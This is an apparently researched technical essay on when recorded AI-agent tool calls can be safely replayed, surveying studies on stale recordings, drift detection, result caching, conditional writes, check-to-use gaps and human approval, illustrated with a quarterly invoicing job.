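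The researchers proved the checker's main properties in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and ran 19 tests on the program. The guarantee holds only if someone supplies the right rules and every tool call passes through the software. The record also has to show which calls refer to the same action, because the text of the calls may not make this clear. For example, a send_email call repeated after a crash on 2 March is still for the March invoice and should reuse its authorisation. The call on 2 June may have the same recipient and file name, but it is for a new invoice and needs a new authorisation.

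## How often recordings go out of date, and whether it shows before a run

Under all four views, a recording can go out of date, but the views differ on how often this happens and whether anyone would notice. If drift is rare and nearly always causes an error, a firm can reasonably replay without checks and make a new recording whenever a run fails. But a firm that does this when drift is common and causes no error sends wrong bills until a client complains.

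The earlier calculation used a 1% chance of an unnoticed change only as an illustration. The closest real figures come from recorded tests of websites and from the written procedures that agents follow.

### How fast recorded web tests break

In recorded web testing, a tester clicks through a site while a tool such as Selenium IDE records each action. The tool later repeats the actions on new versions of the site to check whether they still work. It finds each button or field by a selector, or locator, such as "the element whose id is user_name".

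Hammoudi (2016), in *Why Do Record/Replay Tests of Web Applications Break?*, followed eight web applications through 453 versions. She recorded tests on the earliest version of each application and ran them on each later version in turn, repairing those that broke before moving on. The tests broke 1,065 times. That would be about one breakage for every twenty tests run on a new version, assuming each set of tests was its final size throughout.

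Hammoudi sorted the causes into five groups: locators that no longer find their target, values the application no longer accepts or offers, pages that have started or stopped needing a reload, longer or shorter user sessions, and pop-up boxes that have appeared or disappeared. In one case, a new version of PHPFusion, a program for managing websites, changed a field's id from user_name to AdminUsername, so the test could no longer find the field. *ReproBreak* (Santos de Moura, Adamietz and colleagues, 2026) reports that locators caused 73.6% of the breakages.

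This figure is a share of breakages, not of tests, but people often round it to 74% and misquote it. *Erratum* (Brisset, Rouvoy and colleagues, 2021) gives it as the share of web tests that break because of a locator. *A Systematic Literature Review of Test Breakage Prevention and Repair Techniques* (Imtiaz, Sherin and colleagues, 2019) cites an unrelated 74%, the largest share of a test suite that small changes to an application have broken.

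Hammoudi's rate is per version, but a firm that replays a job every quarter needs a rate per month. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, come closer to measuring one. They took another team's recordings, published in mid-2023, of people carrying out tasks on real websites, and turned the clicks and typing into scripts. When they ran the longest script for each of 120 sites in late 2024, all 120 failed.

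That result looks worse than it is, because some of the scripts might have failed on the first day. The researchers generated them from saved copies of the pages, so nothing shows that they would have worked in 2023. In 66 of the 120 cases, the automation software contributed to the failure, for example by not scrolling a button into view.

The follow-up avoids this problem. Zhang and colleagues repaired the scripts until each had passed at least twice, then ran them again about six months later, and 81.7% of them broke. At a constant rate, about a quarter of the scripts still working would break each month, and 57% would break in the three months between two invoices.

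These were long tasks on busy commercial websites, so the rate is a poor guide to a job that makes five calls to a file system, an exchange-rate service and a mail server. Zhang and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that test cases have a typical half-life of 5 to 12 months. With those half-lives, 16% to 34% of test cases would fail within three months.

One of the listed causes, also seen in agent recordings, is input tied too closely to a time or situation, such as a date that has since passed. It affected 42 of the 120 scripts.

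ReproBreak measures how often a changed locator had actually broken in tests for Cypress and Playwright, two newer tools. Santos de Moura and colleagues searched 359 open-source projects and found 9,572 locator changes in 211 of them. Developers sometimes change a locator that still works, so the researchers checked whether each change had been necessary. They ran the test with the new locator, then put the old one back and ran the test again on the same version of the application. If the test then failed, they counted the old locator as broken.

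This check requires a working copy of the application, and the researchers could build one for only four of the ten projects with the most changes. Of the 580 changes they checked in those four, 449 (77%) were real breaks and 131 were unnecessary. The share of real breaks ranged from 55% in NASA's Open MCT to 96% in Angular-Slickgrid. Counting developers' edits to locators therefore overstates how often the locators break, by an amount that varies widely between projects.

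### Why web tests make drift look louder than it is

These studies count only failures that somebody noticed. Imtiaz and colleagues define a breakage as a test that stops early because the application has changed. A script that clicks the wrong button but runs to the end doesn't count as broken. The 74% therefore describes the causes of visible failures and doesn't measure how many failures were silent.

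ReproBreak has the same gap. If an old locator now matched a different button but the test still passed, ReproBreak would count that locator among the 131 that still worked.

Web tests also detect more problems than replays do, because they contain assertions, which are statements that must be true for the test to pass. Brisset and colleagues give the example of a test that clicks a button and then asserts that the page contains a message confirming that the form was sent. One of Hammoudi's categories consists of assertions that failed because of an unexpected value. Without the assertion, the same steps could have run to the end and reported success. A recorded task has no assertions unless somebody adds them, and the invoicing job has none.

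Hammoudi also kept the data stable. She filled each application's database herself and changed the data only when a new version of the application required it. Her 1,065 breakages therefore leave out the kind of change that spoils the June invoice, such as a client moving or an exchange rate changing. Web tests are good evidence that interfaces change often, but they can't show that a replay would fail visibly when the data change.

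### Values that a procedure needs and values that it only mentions

Agents also work from skills, such as the written instructions that Codex drafts from a user's demonstration. According to *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a skill includes conditions for when to use it and when to stop, which a recording lacks. But both skills and recordings contain web addresses, file names and settings that can go out of date.

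Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, tried to find outdated skills before an agent uses them. Checking every address and version number in a skill would flag many changes that don't matter. For example, the release of version 2.2 of a package is harmless if the skill only mentions version 2.1 in a comment, but a skill that installs version 2.1 fails if that version is no longer available. Fan and colleagues call a value operational if the skill needs it to work and incidental if the text merely mentions it. From each operational value they derive an environment contract, which is an assumption that a program can test, such as "this address still responds".

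The program SkillGuard first searches the skill for 15 families of patterns, including web addresses, package versions and environment variables. A language model then labels each value as operational or incidental and adds assumptions that a pattern search would miss, such as the expected format of a response. Finally, SkillGuard tests the operational values against a list of known changes or against live sources such as package registries. It ignores the incidental values, even if they have changed.

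To test the program, the researchers built DriftBench, a set of 880 pairs. Each pair consists of a skill that used to work and a later situation:

| What happened to the skill or its surroundings | Pairs |
|---|---|
| a harmful change that one model proposed and another model and the researchers checked | 174 |
| a harmful change found in public registries and changelogs | 107 |
| nothing | 49 |
| a change of formatting only | 300 |
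| a changed value that doesn't affect whether the skill works | 250 |

The last three rows cover the 599 controls, where any alarm is a false alarm. People audited 176 of the 880 pairs and corrected details in 14, but didn't change any verdict on whether the skill had drifted.

| Method | Drift found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| compare the old and new text | 30% | 0% |
| test every value, without contracts | 30% | 40% |
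| scan for outdated packages | 11% | 10% |
| extract contracts in a single pass | 45% | 0% |
| SkillGuard | 76% | 0% |

SkillGuard raised no false alarms in 599 controls, so its actual false-alarm rate on such cases is probably below 0.6%. The share of drift it found ranged from 24% to 76%, depending on which of five models labeled the values.

The 40% for testing every value can't come from the same 599 controls. Fan and colleagues also report that 60% of that method's alarms were correct. Combined with the two rates in the table, this implies a sample with about half as many unchanged cases as drifted ones, whereas DriftBench has about twice as many. Different cases may therefore explain part of the difference between 40% and zero.

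### What SkillGuard found in 49 real skills

The researchers also ran SkillGuard on 49 real skills without telling it what had changed. They had already found drift in 22 of them. SkillGuard flagged 14 skills, including 12 of those 22, so 86% of its alarms were correct and it found 55% of the drifted skills. The researchers later reexamined the two apparent false alarms and decided that both were real drift, but kept the original figures.

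The figure of 22 out of 49 is one of the few measurements of how common drift is, but it isn't a failure rate. The two reclassified cases were a documentation page that had moved and a dead link, and an agent could probably finish many tasks despite either.

SkillGuard raised no alarm for 35 skills, but 10 of them had drifted. The absence of an alarm lowered the chance of drift from 45% to 29%. In the earlier example of a wrong bill, the chance that the recording was still valid had to be above 98%. Not every drifted skill would fail, but the absence of a SkillGuard alarm is far from enough for that kind of job.

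SkillGuard seems to miss some types of change more often than others, although the numbers are tiny. With the best model, it found all eight changed addresses and version numbers, but only three of five changes to data schemas and two of three changes to authentication. An address is easy to find in a text and test, while a new login procedure may not alter any single value in the skill.

Finding the broken assumption also helps with repair. A model that was told which contract had failed repaired 25 of 32 skills in one round. When told only that the skill was stale, it repaired 2 of 20. With a plain description of the change, it repaired 12 of 20, which isn't significantly worse than with the contract. None of the three skills with authentication changes was repaired.

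Fan and colleagues studied written procedures, not raw recordings, so these percentages don't apply directly to replay, but the distinction between operational and incidental values does. In clients.csv, the client's address is operational for the invoicing job and another client's telephone number is incidental. A replay program that stops at any difference in the file makes the same mistake as a monitor that tests every value.

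Sorting the values is harder in a recording, though, because a skill usually explains what a value is for. A recording also has more values that can go out of date. A skill that tells the agent to "convert the fee at today's rate" doesn't contain a specific rate like 0.92, so a new exchange rate can't make it wrong. For jobs that depend on changing data, recordings probably drift more often than skills.

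### Procedures that go stale without a warning

A software release can also make a skill wrong without any sign in the skill. The file still loads, and agents still find and follow it. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) calls this silent staleness and tests whether agents can correct it when they have a full list of what the release changed.

The benchmark covers 105 releases of 57 public software projects, most of them AI tools. For each release, two models wrote skills from the code of the old version, and an expert picked the better set and corrected it. The researchers used the official record of code changes to mark every line in the skills that the release had made wrong. They found 12,217 such lines, with a median of 92 per release.

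Removing a single setting can make one line of a script fail with an error and another fail silently. For example, version 2.3.0 of Flask, a Python library for building websites, removed the setting FLASK_ENV, which several lines of an older skill depended on. A line that reads the setting through Flask now raises an error. A line that sets the environment variable still runs, because a program can set any variable, but Flask ignores the variable.

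In the test itself, an agent receives the old skills and the record of code changes, and has to update the skills without touching lines that are still correct. Let G be the set of lines that the release made wrong, and R the set of old lines that the agent removed or rewrote. Then

recall = |G ∩ R| / |G|

precision = |G ∩ R| / |R|

F₁ = 2|G ∩ R| / (|G| + |R|)

where the bars count lines. Recall falls if the agent leaves wrong lines in place, precision falls if it changes good ones, and F₁ combines the two.

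Six agents had average F₁ scores between 29.9% and 69.7%, with Claude Opus 4.6 doing best. GPT-5.4 corrected the largest share of wrong lines (74.6% recall), but on average about 44% of the lines it changed had not been marked as wrong. MiniMax-M2.5 mostly left the skills unchanged and corrected only 22.6% of the wrong lines. Naming the affected files for 20 of the hardest releases raised the average score from 32.8% to 45.0%, so finding the right file was only part of the difficulty. These models date from early 2026 or before, and current ones may do better.

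The benchmark can't be used to estimate how common staleness is, because it leaves out releases that didn't affect the skills. No agents carried out tasks with the stale skills either, so the 12,217 lines aren't a count of silent failures during a run. The results do show that publishing a list of changes doesn't ensure that anyone, human or model, will correct every procedure the changes affect.

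A program can search a list of changes for the exact tool and parameter names in the recorded calls, without interpreting any prose. But it would miss a changed default. The create_repository call that Kim and Kang studied contained only a name, so a search for "private" in the recording would have found nothing.

### Rehearsing the read calls between runs

A firm can check a recording for drift without waiting for a release or a failed run. It runs only the calls that read data and compares the results with the stored ones. If those calls really are read-only, the check changes nothing, so the firm can repeat it as often as it likes.

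Tham, Garcia and Hahn (2026), in *Internal APIs Are All You Need*, describe Unbrowse, a product of Tham's company. While an agent browses a website, Unbrowse records the requests that the pages send to the site's own servers, so that agents can later make them without a browser. Every six hours, a background process on the user's machine, called the rehearsal loop, repeats the safe GET requests (GET is the standard web method for fetching data). It compares the structure of each response with a stored schema and marks the request for another check if a field has disappeared or changed type. The software also counts consecutive failures, but Tham and colleagues had not yet connected this count to a rule for retiring requests that keep failing.

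Unbrowse also gives each request a freshness score,

freshness = 1 / (1 + d/30)

where d is the number of days since the last update. It is one of several scores that decide which request an agent sees first. After 30 days it has fallen to one half, and a request last updated on 2 March would score about 0.25 on 2 June. The formula ages everything at the same speed, although an exchange rate may be out of date within hours and a file name may be good for years.

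Suppose the firm had rehearsed steps 1 and 2 of the invoicing job in this way throughout the spring:

| Change before 2 June | What the rehearsal shows |
|---|---|
| the exchange-rate service closes | an error, perhaps weeks before the invoice is due |
| get_rate renames the field that contains the rate | a missing field |
| get_rate starts to return dollars per euro | nothing, because the result is still a number |
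| the rate falls from 0.92 to 0.88 | nothing, for the same reason |
| the client has a new address | nothing, because the column still contains text |
| the firm revokes the job's permission to send e-mail | nothing, because a rehearsal sends no e-mail |
| the recorded due date passes | nothing, because no read call contains it |

The changes the rehearsal catches would often have caused a visible error anyway, but it finds them while somebody still has time to fix the job. It misses changes that make the June invoice wrong without causing an error. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) describes silent tool failures of this kind, in which a result has the expected format but violates a requirement on the outcome.

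Comparing the values as well would catch the new rate and address, but it would also produce an alarm nearly every day because exchange rates change so often. The firm would therefore again have to decide which values matter and how large a change is worth reporting.

Even without alarms, a log of the values would let the firm measure how quickly its data change instead of guessing. Between 2 March and 2 June, a rehearsal every six hours would read the exchange rate and the client's row about 368 times. The firm would see that the rate moves constantly and that the address changed once. It could conclude that the rate has to be an input to every run and that the address needs a check before each e-mail.

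### The measurement that is missing

No published study appears to have replayed a large set of agent recordings over several months and counted the silent failures. Several come close. *VERSE* (2026) describes re-executing coding agents' commands and file edits in their original order, but it does so to find the steps that caused a failure, not to see how recordings go out of date. *Trace2Eval*'s replay scores come from workspaces that agents had rebuilt to match the recording. EchoPath's test of starting screens used stored screenshots, and the phone experiment with SkillDroid hardly changed the data the tasks depended on.

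To settle the matter, a study would have to replay each recording at intervals against current data, with payments and e-mails diverted so that they reach nobody. It would also have to check each outcome without relying on the replay's own report. For the invoicing job, a short program could calculate the correct amount, due date and address and compare them with the diverted e-mail. Writing such a program for every recorded task takes a lot of work, which may be why nobody has done such a study.

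The study would also need about 300 independent replays without a single silent failure to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of replays fail silently. Researchers would need hundreds of different recordings, because replaying the same one repeatedly adds little information. The recordings would have to come from jobs whose data change at different speeds, and the researchers would have to report results for each type of job, because an average over weather logs and invoices, for example, wouldn't accurately describe either.

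## What a check at the moment of a call can catch

Nobody has measured how often recordings fail silently, so a firm that replays one needs a way to stop a bad call before it does harm. Supporters of state checks think a check can do this, while more cautious people expect any check to miss some changes. Who is right depends on what the check compares and whether the state can change after the check but before the call takes effect.

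### Hashing everything the recording read

Build systems, which turn source code into finished programs, face a similar problem when they decide which files to rebuild after a change. One solution is a verifying trace. When the system builds util.o from util.c and util.h, it stores a hash of each input. At the next build, it hashes both inputs again. If neither hash has changed, the existing util.o is still correct and the system keeps it. Otherwise, it rebuilds util.o and stores the new hashes. *Which Archived Results Survive a Rule Change?* (2026) applies a similar check to archived results.

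A recording can include the same kind of trace. If X is the set of everything the agent read, the replay goes ahead only if

hash of x now = hash of x when recorded, for every x in X.

If a changed input produces the same intermediate file as before, some build systems don't rebuild anything that depends on that file. Similarly, the replay program can extract the client's row from clients.csv and hash only that row, so that a change to another client's row doesn't block the invoice.

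Unlike a build system, which does nothing when its inputs haven't changed, a replay of an invoicing call sends another invoice. Comparing hashes can confirm that the recorded values are current, but not that a bill is due.

The list of inputs also has to be complete, and a shell command can read files that its arguments don't mention. *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that speeds up coding agents by guessing the next tool calls and running them early in private copies of the workspace. The software traces each call and records every file that the call read, wrote, or looked for and didn't find. Missing files matter because a program may use its default settings only while no settings file exists.

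When the agent catches up, the software uses an early result only if it passes four tests:

1. The agent has asked for exactly that call.
2. Everything the call read is unchanged, and every file it failed to find is still missing.
3. The stored output is intact.
4. The software can still apply the call's changes to the real workspace.

Yu and colleagues audited 4,010 of these decisions and found no wrongly accepted result, so the true rate of wrong acceptances is probably below 0.075%. They also planted 20 hidden dependencies, such as a file that appeared after a failed search, and the software stopped all 20.

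This is strong evidence that checking inputs works for files. But the software doesn't reuse results in the hard cases, which are calls with irreversible effects and calls whose inputs it can't trace. It runs those normally. In the invoicing job, they would include send_email and probably get_rate, whose answer comes from a remote server. The early results were also recent, because the software ran only a few steps ahead of the agent.

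### Results with an expiry time

If a program can't see whether a source has changed, it can limit how long it trusts a stored result. Zhai, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *ToolCaching*, do this for agents that repeat the same calls. A language model labels each call as a request for information or a command, and assigns a lifetime to the result:

| Kind of call | Default lifetime |
|---|---|
| command, such as sending a message | 0 seconds |
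| real-time data | 60 seconds |
| result of a calculation | 300 seconds |
| static knowledge | 3,600 seconds |

The software then applies fixed rules about what to store. It never stores the result of a command, or any result with a lifetime of 60 seconds or less, so by default it would fetch a live exchange rate every time.

On 50 calls that people had labelled, the model got one type wrong (98% accuracy) and four lifetimes wrong (92%). A single wrong type can be serious. If the model mistook send_email for a request for information, the cache could later return "sent" without sending an email.

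When its storage could hold all results, the software answered 51% of calls from storage in a film-recommendation test and cut the running time from 16.2 to 10.7 seconds. On factual questions that also needed arithmetic, it answered 29% from storage and cut the time from 15.9 to 12.2 seconds. Zhai and colleagues didn't count how many of the stored answers were out of date.

*Tool Cache Agent*, which does report wrong answers, describes a system called ToolCacheAgent. A model uses the tools' names and descriptions to sort them into tools that read and tools that write. For each reading tool, the model decides whether results are static, temporary or unsuitable for storage, and sets a lifetime where one applies. For each writing tool, it lists the stored reads that a write makes obsolete. For example, it might list get_order as affected by delete_order and note that both identify the order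 by its number. When the agent deletes order 17, the software then discards only the stored result for that order.

The researchers tested these rules on 582 recorded calls from simulated retail tasks. With lifetimes alone, 35 results were wrong. Adding the rules about writes reduced that to 6. The remaining errors came from hidden dependencies. One tool that changes the items in an order also updates the customer's record, but its arguments don't include the customer's number, so the software kept the old record. On other benchmarks, ToolCacheAgent made agents up to 1.69 times as fast without lowering their accuracy.

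Such rules work only for writes that pass through the cache. If the bookkeeper edits clients.csv in a spreadsheet program, the edit involves no tool call, so the software doesn't discard the old row. The lifetimes also serve partly to manage storage. In one experiment, ToolCacheAgent shortened the lifetime of search results from an hour to ten minutes and then to one minute because memory was short and few searches repeated, not because the answers had started to change faster.

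An expiry time gives real protection only if it suits the data. If changes arrive at random at an average rate λ, the chance that a value has changed after a time T is

1 − e^(−λT)

Suppose a client moves once every three years on average. After the 92 days between 2 March and 2 June, the recorded address has about an 8% chance of being wrong. Keeping that chance below 1% would require the address to expire after 11 days, which would block every quarterly replay. Reading clients.csv again is easier and more accurate.

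### Making the write conditional

If a program checks a file and then writes to it, somebody else can change the file in between. A conditional write prevents this by leaving the comparison to the service that holds the file. Over HTTP, the protocol of the web, it works as follows:

1. The replay program requests the ledger, and the server returns the contents with an ETag, a label for that version.
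2. The program sends the new contents with the same label in a header called If-Match.
3. The server compares the label with the current version. If they match, it performs the write. If not, it returns error 412 and leaves the ledger alone.

The 2014 HTTP specification edited by Fielding gives the prevention of lost updates as a purpose of such conditions.

The protection depends on which label the replay sends. If the program reads the ledger on 2 June and sends the new label with the contents recorded in March, the write succeeds and erases the bookkeeper's entries from the spring. If it sends the label from March, the server rejects the write. Retrying with the old label doesn't help, because the request "fails identically every time", according to the reference site http.dev. The program should instead read the current ledger, add the new line, and send the result with the label from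 that read.

A related header, `If-None-Match: *`, allows a write only if the file doesn't exist yet. If the firm names each invoice file after the client and the quarter, the server refuses the write at step 3 of a second replay on the same day, and the replay can stop before it bills the client twice. A crash between steps 3 and 5 would also leave the file in place, so a retry has to check whether the e-mail went out.

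Not every server supports these conditions. Thomson (2025) confirmed on the HTTP working group's mailing list that servers need to evaluate If-Match only if they choose to support it. A server that ignores the header performs the write and reports success. Before relying on If-Match, a developer should try writing to a test file with a deliberately wrong label and confirm that the server refuses.

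### Which changes should block a write

A version check blocks a write after any change to the record, even a harmless one. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) compared this check with narrower and broader rules in PostgreSQL, using 16 operations such as deleting a stored file or granting someone a role. In most trials, a second program changed the data just before the write, and only some of these changes made the operation wrong.

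| Rule | Unsafe writes, share of all trials | Harmless changes that blocked the write | Safe completions, share of all trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| write without checking | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| check, then write as a separate step | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| write only if nothing in the database has changed | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| write only if the record's version is the same | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
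| write only if the stated condition still holds | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

Checking in a separate step did no better than not checking, because the researchers placed every change between the check and the write. When changes came at random times, at most 0.2% of writes checked this way were unsafe.

The last rule looks perfect only because every harmful change in these trials broke a written condition. The researchers also tried five changes that the conditions didn't cover, and the rule let them all through. In one, the condition required an approval but not a current one, so the program granted a role on an expired approval. The version check stopped the three changes that altered the record itself but missed the two that happened in other tables.

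For the invoicing job, the firm could therefore use a condition to check facts it understands, such as that the ledger has no line for this quarter. It could add a version check for records where an unexpected change would matter, such as the client's row.

The software should keep the version number instead of relying on a model to supply it. When models supplied it, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write, compared with none when the software kept it. The unsafe writes occurred because models sometimes gave a number other than the one they had seen. Phi-4-mini, a small model, did so in 43.7% of its proposals.

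The message a model receives after a blocked call also affects whether it retries. Zheng and colleagues looked at 1,839 blocked writes that no model should have tried again. The models retried 48.2% of the time when the message reported only that the version had changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the data, but 1.6% of the time when it included the failed condition and the current value. These were small open models, and larger ones may need less help. Still, a replay program that falls back to a model should pass on "the client's address has changed" with both addresses, not just "check failed".

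### The gap between check and use

The time between checking a state and acting on it is the check-to-use gap. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied it in AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, chat and office tasks. They kept the 66 tasks that required at least two tool calls and went through the reference solutions by hand. In 56 of them, a later call relied on something that an earlier call had read and that could have changed in the meantime. They then tested three defences with GPT-4o:

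| Defence | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| rewriting the request | a model rewords the task to discourage plans that check first and act later | exposed plans fell from 55 to 53 |
| monitoring | a model labels risky pairs of tools in advance, and software halts the run when it meets one | found 25% of the exposed sequences in the reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans |
| fusing tools | software runs both calls as one operation, without the model in between | the average gap in chat tasks fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds |

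With all three in place, the share of executed runs with such a flaw fell from 12% to 8%, and the gap fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds. In a set of 66 tasks, the first drop is from about eight runs to about five, which could be chance. The shorter gap is the more convincing result. However, a fused tool still makes two calls, and another program can change the data between them.

Replay without a model has the same advantage as fused tools, because no model runs between the calls. If the replay program reads the client's address on 2 June and passes it straight to send_email, the gap between reading the address and using it is shorter than in a live agent's run, but if the program uses the recorded address, the gap is three months.

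Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested what happens when data change between an agent's reading a page and acting on it. They ran ten open-source browser agents on 14 cases, nine on pages they had built and five on real websites. In one case, the agent was supposed to buy a ticket only if it cost no more than 600 dollars, but the price rose from 500 dollars when the agent read the page to 700 by the time it clicked. All ten agents failed every case in which a value changed or a code expired. Three withstood layout changes because they identify a button by its place in the page's code instead of its position on the screen.

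The researchers' defence monitors the page from the moment the agent reads it. Just before the agent acts, it checks for any change in the page's text, structure or layout. If it finds one, it cancels the action and alerts the user. In tests on one agent, with each of the 14 cases run ten times, the agent failed in every case without the defence and in none with it. Adding a warning to the prompt to be careful about page updates made no difference.

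Jiang and colleagues' check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step and left a gap of about 0.13 seconds, compared with about 10 seconds of planning. Even when they timed page changes to fall near the action, only two or three in 1,000 got through. They acknowledge that a refreshed advertisement can also stop the agent, but they don't report how often that happens.

This defence would not protect the June invoice, because it compares the page with how it looked a few seconds earlier, not with the conditions the March recording depended on.

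To remove the last 0.13 seconds, the researchers propose a new browser function that would perform an action, such as a click, only if a given condition still holds, as a conditional write does for data.

### When the condition depends on another service

A conditional write works because one service holds both the data it checks and the data it changes, so it can check and write in a single step. No single service can do this for the invoicing e-mail, because the address is in clients.csv and the mail server can't read that file. The bookkeeper can therefore correct the address after the replay program has found it unchanged but before the program sends the e-mail.

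Zheng and colleagues tested a similar case in which the program first checked a separate service for permission and then wrote to the database. When permissions could disappear between the two steps, 9.1% of all writes were unsafe. When permissions changed at random times, at most 0.5% were unsafe.

The problem can arise even between two tables of the same database. In another test, a program was allowed to delete a file only if nothing referred to it. Adding that condition to the delete command worked if the reference was already there. It failed in all 100 trials in which another program was adding a reference at that moment, because the command read the data from before the other program finished. Making both programs lock the file's record before doing anything else prevented every wrong deletion and added about 0.2 milliseconds.

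A lock protects data only if every program that can change the data uses the lock. The firm could lock clients.csv until the mail server accepts the invoice, but a spreadsheet program may ignore the lock. The gateway rules that Zhi and colleagues tested have the same limitation, because they cover only calls that pass through the gateway.

Another solution is to use a value that can't change. "Today's rate" may change between the check and the e-mail, but "the rate published for 2 June" stays the same once the service has published it. If the contract refers to that rate, a delay does no harm.

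For a quarterly invoice, the gap between the check and the e-mail is a tiny risk. If the client's address changes once, at a random moment between 2 March and 2 June, and the gap lasts one second, the chance that the change falls within it is about 1 in 8 million. The gap matters far more when prices change every few seconds or when somebody can gain by timing a change.

### Checks on format and range

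A format check catches damaged data, such as an amount that isn't a number, but the old address and the old amount would pass.

A range check rejects implausible values. It would catch a payment of 9.20 euros after a switch to cents, or an exchange rate of 1.136 after get_rate starts returning dollars per euro. A rule that the due date must be after today would catch 1 April.

Comparing the amount with the previous invoice is riskier, because this check can accept an outdated amount and reject the correct one. The recorded 920 euros equals the previous amount, so it passes however narrow the allowed range is. The correct amount, 880 euros, is 4.3% lower, so a 4% limit would reject it. Recalculating the amount avoids this problem.

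### Dry runs and human approval

A dry run goes through a job without lasting effects and lists what the job would have done. For the June invoice, the firm could do this in the sandbox, with current data and a mail server that delivers nothing.

The files can change while a person reads the list, so the program should apply the changes only if the originals still match the versions the dry run used, as TomasuLLM does with its early results. A dry run also can't show how a remote service will respond to the real call.

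Human approval makes most sense for steps the firm can't undo. In the invoicing job, that step is sending the e-mail, because the firm can correct the invoice file and the ledger. A person who knows the client may also notice something that no rule covers, such as the merger with Halden Ltd.

The approval request has to show what has changed since the call was recorded. "Send invoice for 920 euros?" looks normal to someone who approved the same amount in March, so the request also needs to show that the recorded rate was 0.92 and today's is 0.88. If the same person has to approve every replay, they may stop reading the requests, so the firm could ask for approval only when a comparison finds a difference.

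Time can also pass between the approval and the call. Kim and Kang showed, in an experiment with calls that waited for approval, that a server update can change what an approved call does. The approval should therefore name the exact message, recipient and tool version, and expire after a set time. The program should check all of this again when it sends the e-mail.

### The checks applied to the invoicing job

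| Fault | Check that catches it | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| the amount uses the March rate | recalculate the fee times today's rate | a fee that the client and the firm have renegotiated without updating clients.csv |
| the address is old | hash the client's row | a move that nobody has entered, or a change just before the e-mail |
| the due date has passed | require a date later than today | a future date that is still wrong, such as 1 July instead of 2 July |
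| the replay overwrites the bookkeeper's entries | conditional write with the version just read, after adding to the present contents | nothing, if the server supports the condition and everyone writes through it |
| the firm has already billed this quarter | create the invoice file only if it doesn't exist | an invoice that somebody sent by hand without creating the file |
| get_rate returns dollars per euro | range check on the rate | the same mistake for two currencies of nearly equal value |
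| a tool's default has changed | compare the tool's version with the recorded one | a remote service that changes without a new version number |
| the client has merged with another company | hash the client's row, then ask a person | a merger that the firm hasn't recorded |
| an overdue invoice needs a reminder | compare the ledger with the reminders sent | a payment that the bookkeeper hasn't entered |

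### When replay still pays

Let c be the share of runs that meet a changed state, and m the share of those that the gate misses. The gate is whatever check decides whether the replay may go ahead. If c is 2% and m is 22%, the share of runs that go ahead wrongly is

c × m = 0.02 × 0.22 = 0.0044

or about 4 in 1,000. The 22% comes from EchoPath's test of starting screens, which also refused 2% of the compatible screens. On those figures, 1,000 runs would divide as follows:

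| | Replay goes ahead | Model takes over |
|---|---|---|
| state unchanged | 960 | 20 |
| state changed | 4 | 16 |

Let f be the share of good replays that the gate refuses, S the saving from a correct replay, H the cost of a wrong one, and G the cost of running the gate once. Replay pays on average if

(1 − c) × (1 − f) × S > c × m × H + G

Suppose again that a correct replay saves 1 euro and a wrong bill costs 49 euros. With the gate, the expected saving is 0.96 euros per run and the expected harm is 0.22 euros, so the firm gains 0.74 euros per run before the cost of the gate. Without the gate, the expected saving and the expected harm are both 0.98 euros, so the firm gains nothing. If the gate costs almost nothing, the firm can accept a harm of up to about 218 times the saving from a correct replay, compared with 49 times without the gate.

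Human review of every run would cancel the savings, even if the reviewer caught every error. A two-minute review at 30 euros an hour costs 1 euro, while the replay saves 0.96 euros.

The result depends on the 22% figure, which comes from an offline test on 50 stored screenshots. With so few screenshots, the true share could plausibly be from 13% to 35%, or about 3 to 7 wrong runs in 1,000. A second gate helps only if it checks something other than the screen, because two checks of the same screen tend to miss the same changes.

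The 2% for c is an assumption. For the invoice as recorded, c is close to 1. 2% is more realistic if the replay program takes the rate, amount, address and dates as inputs, because c then covers only changes the program can't handle, such as a merger or a new contract.
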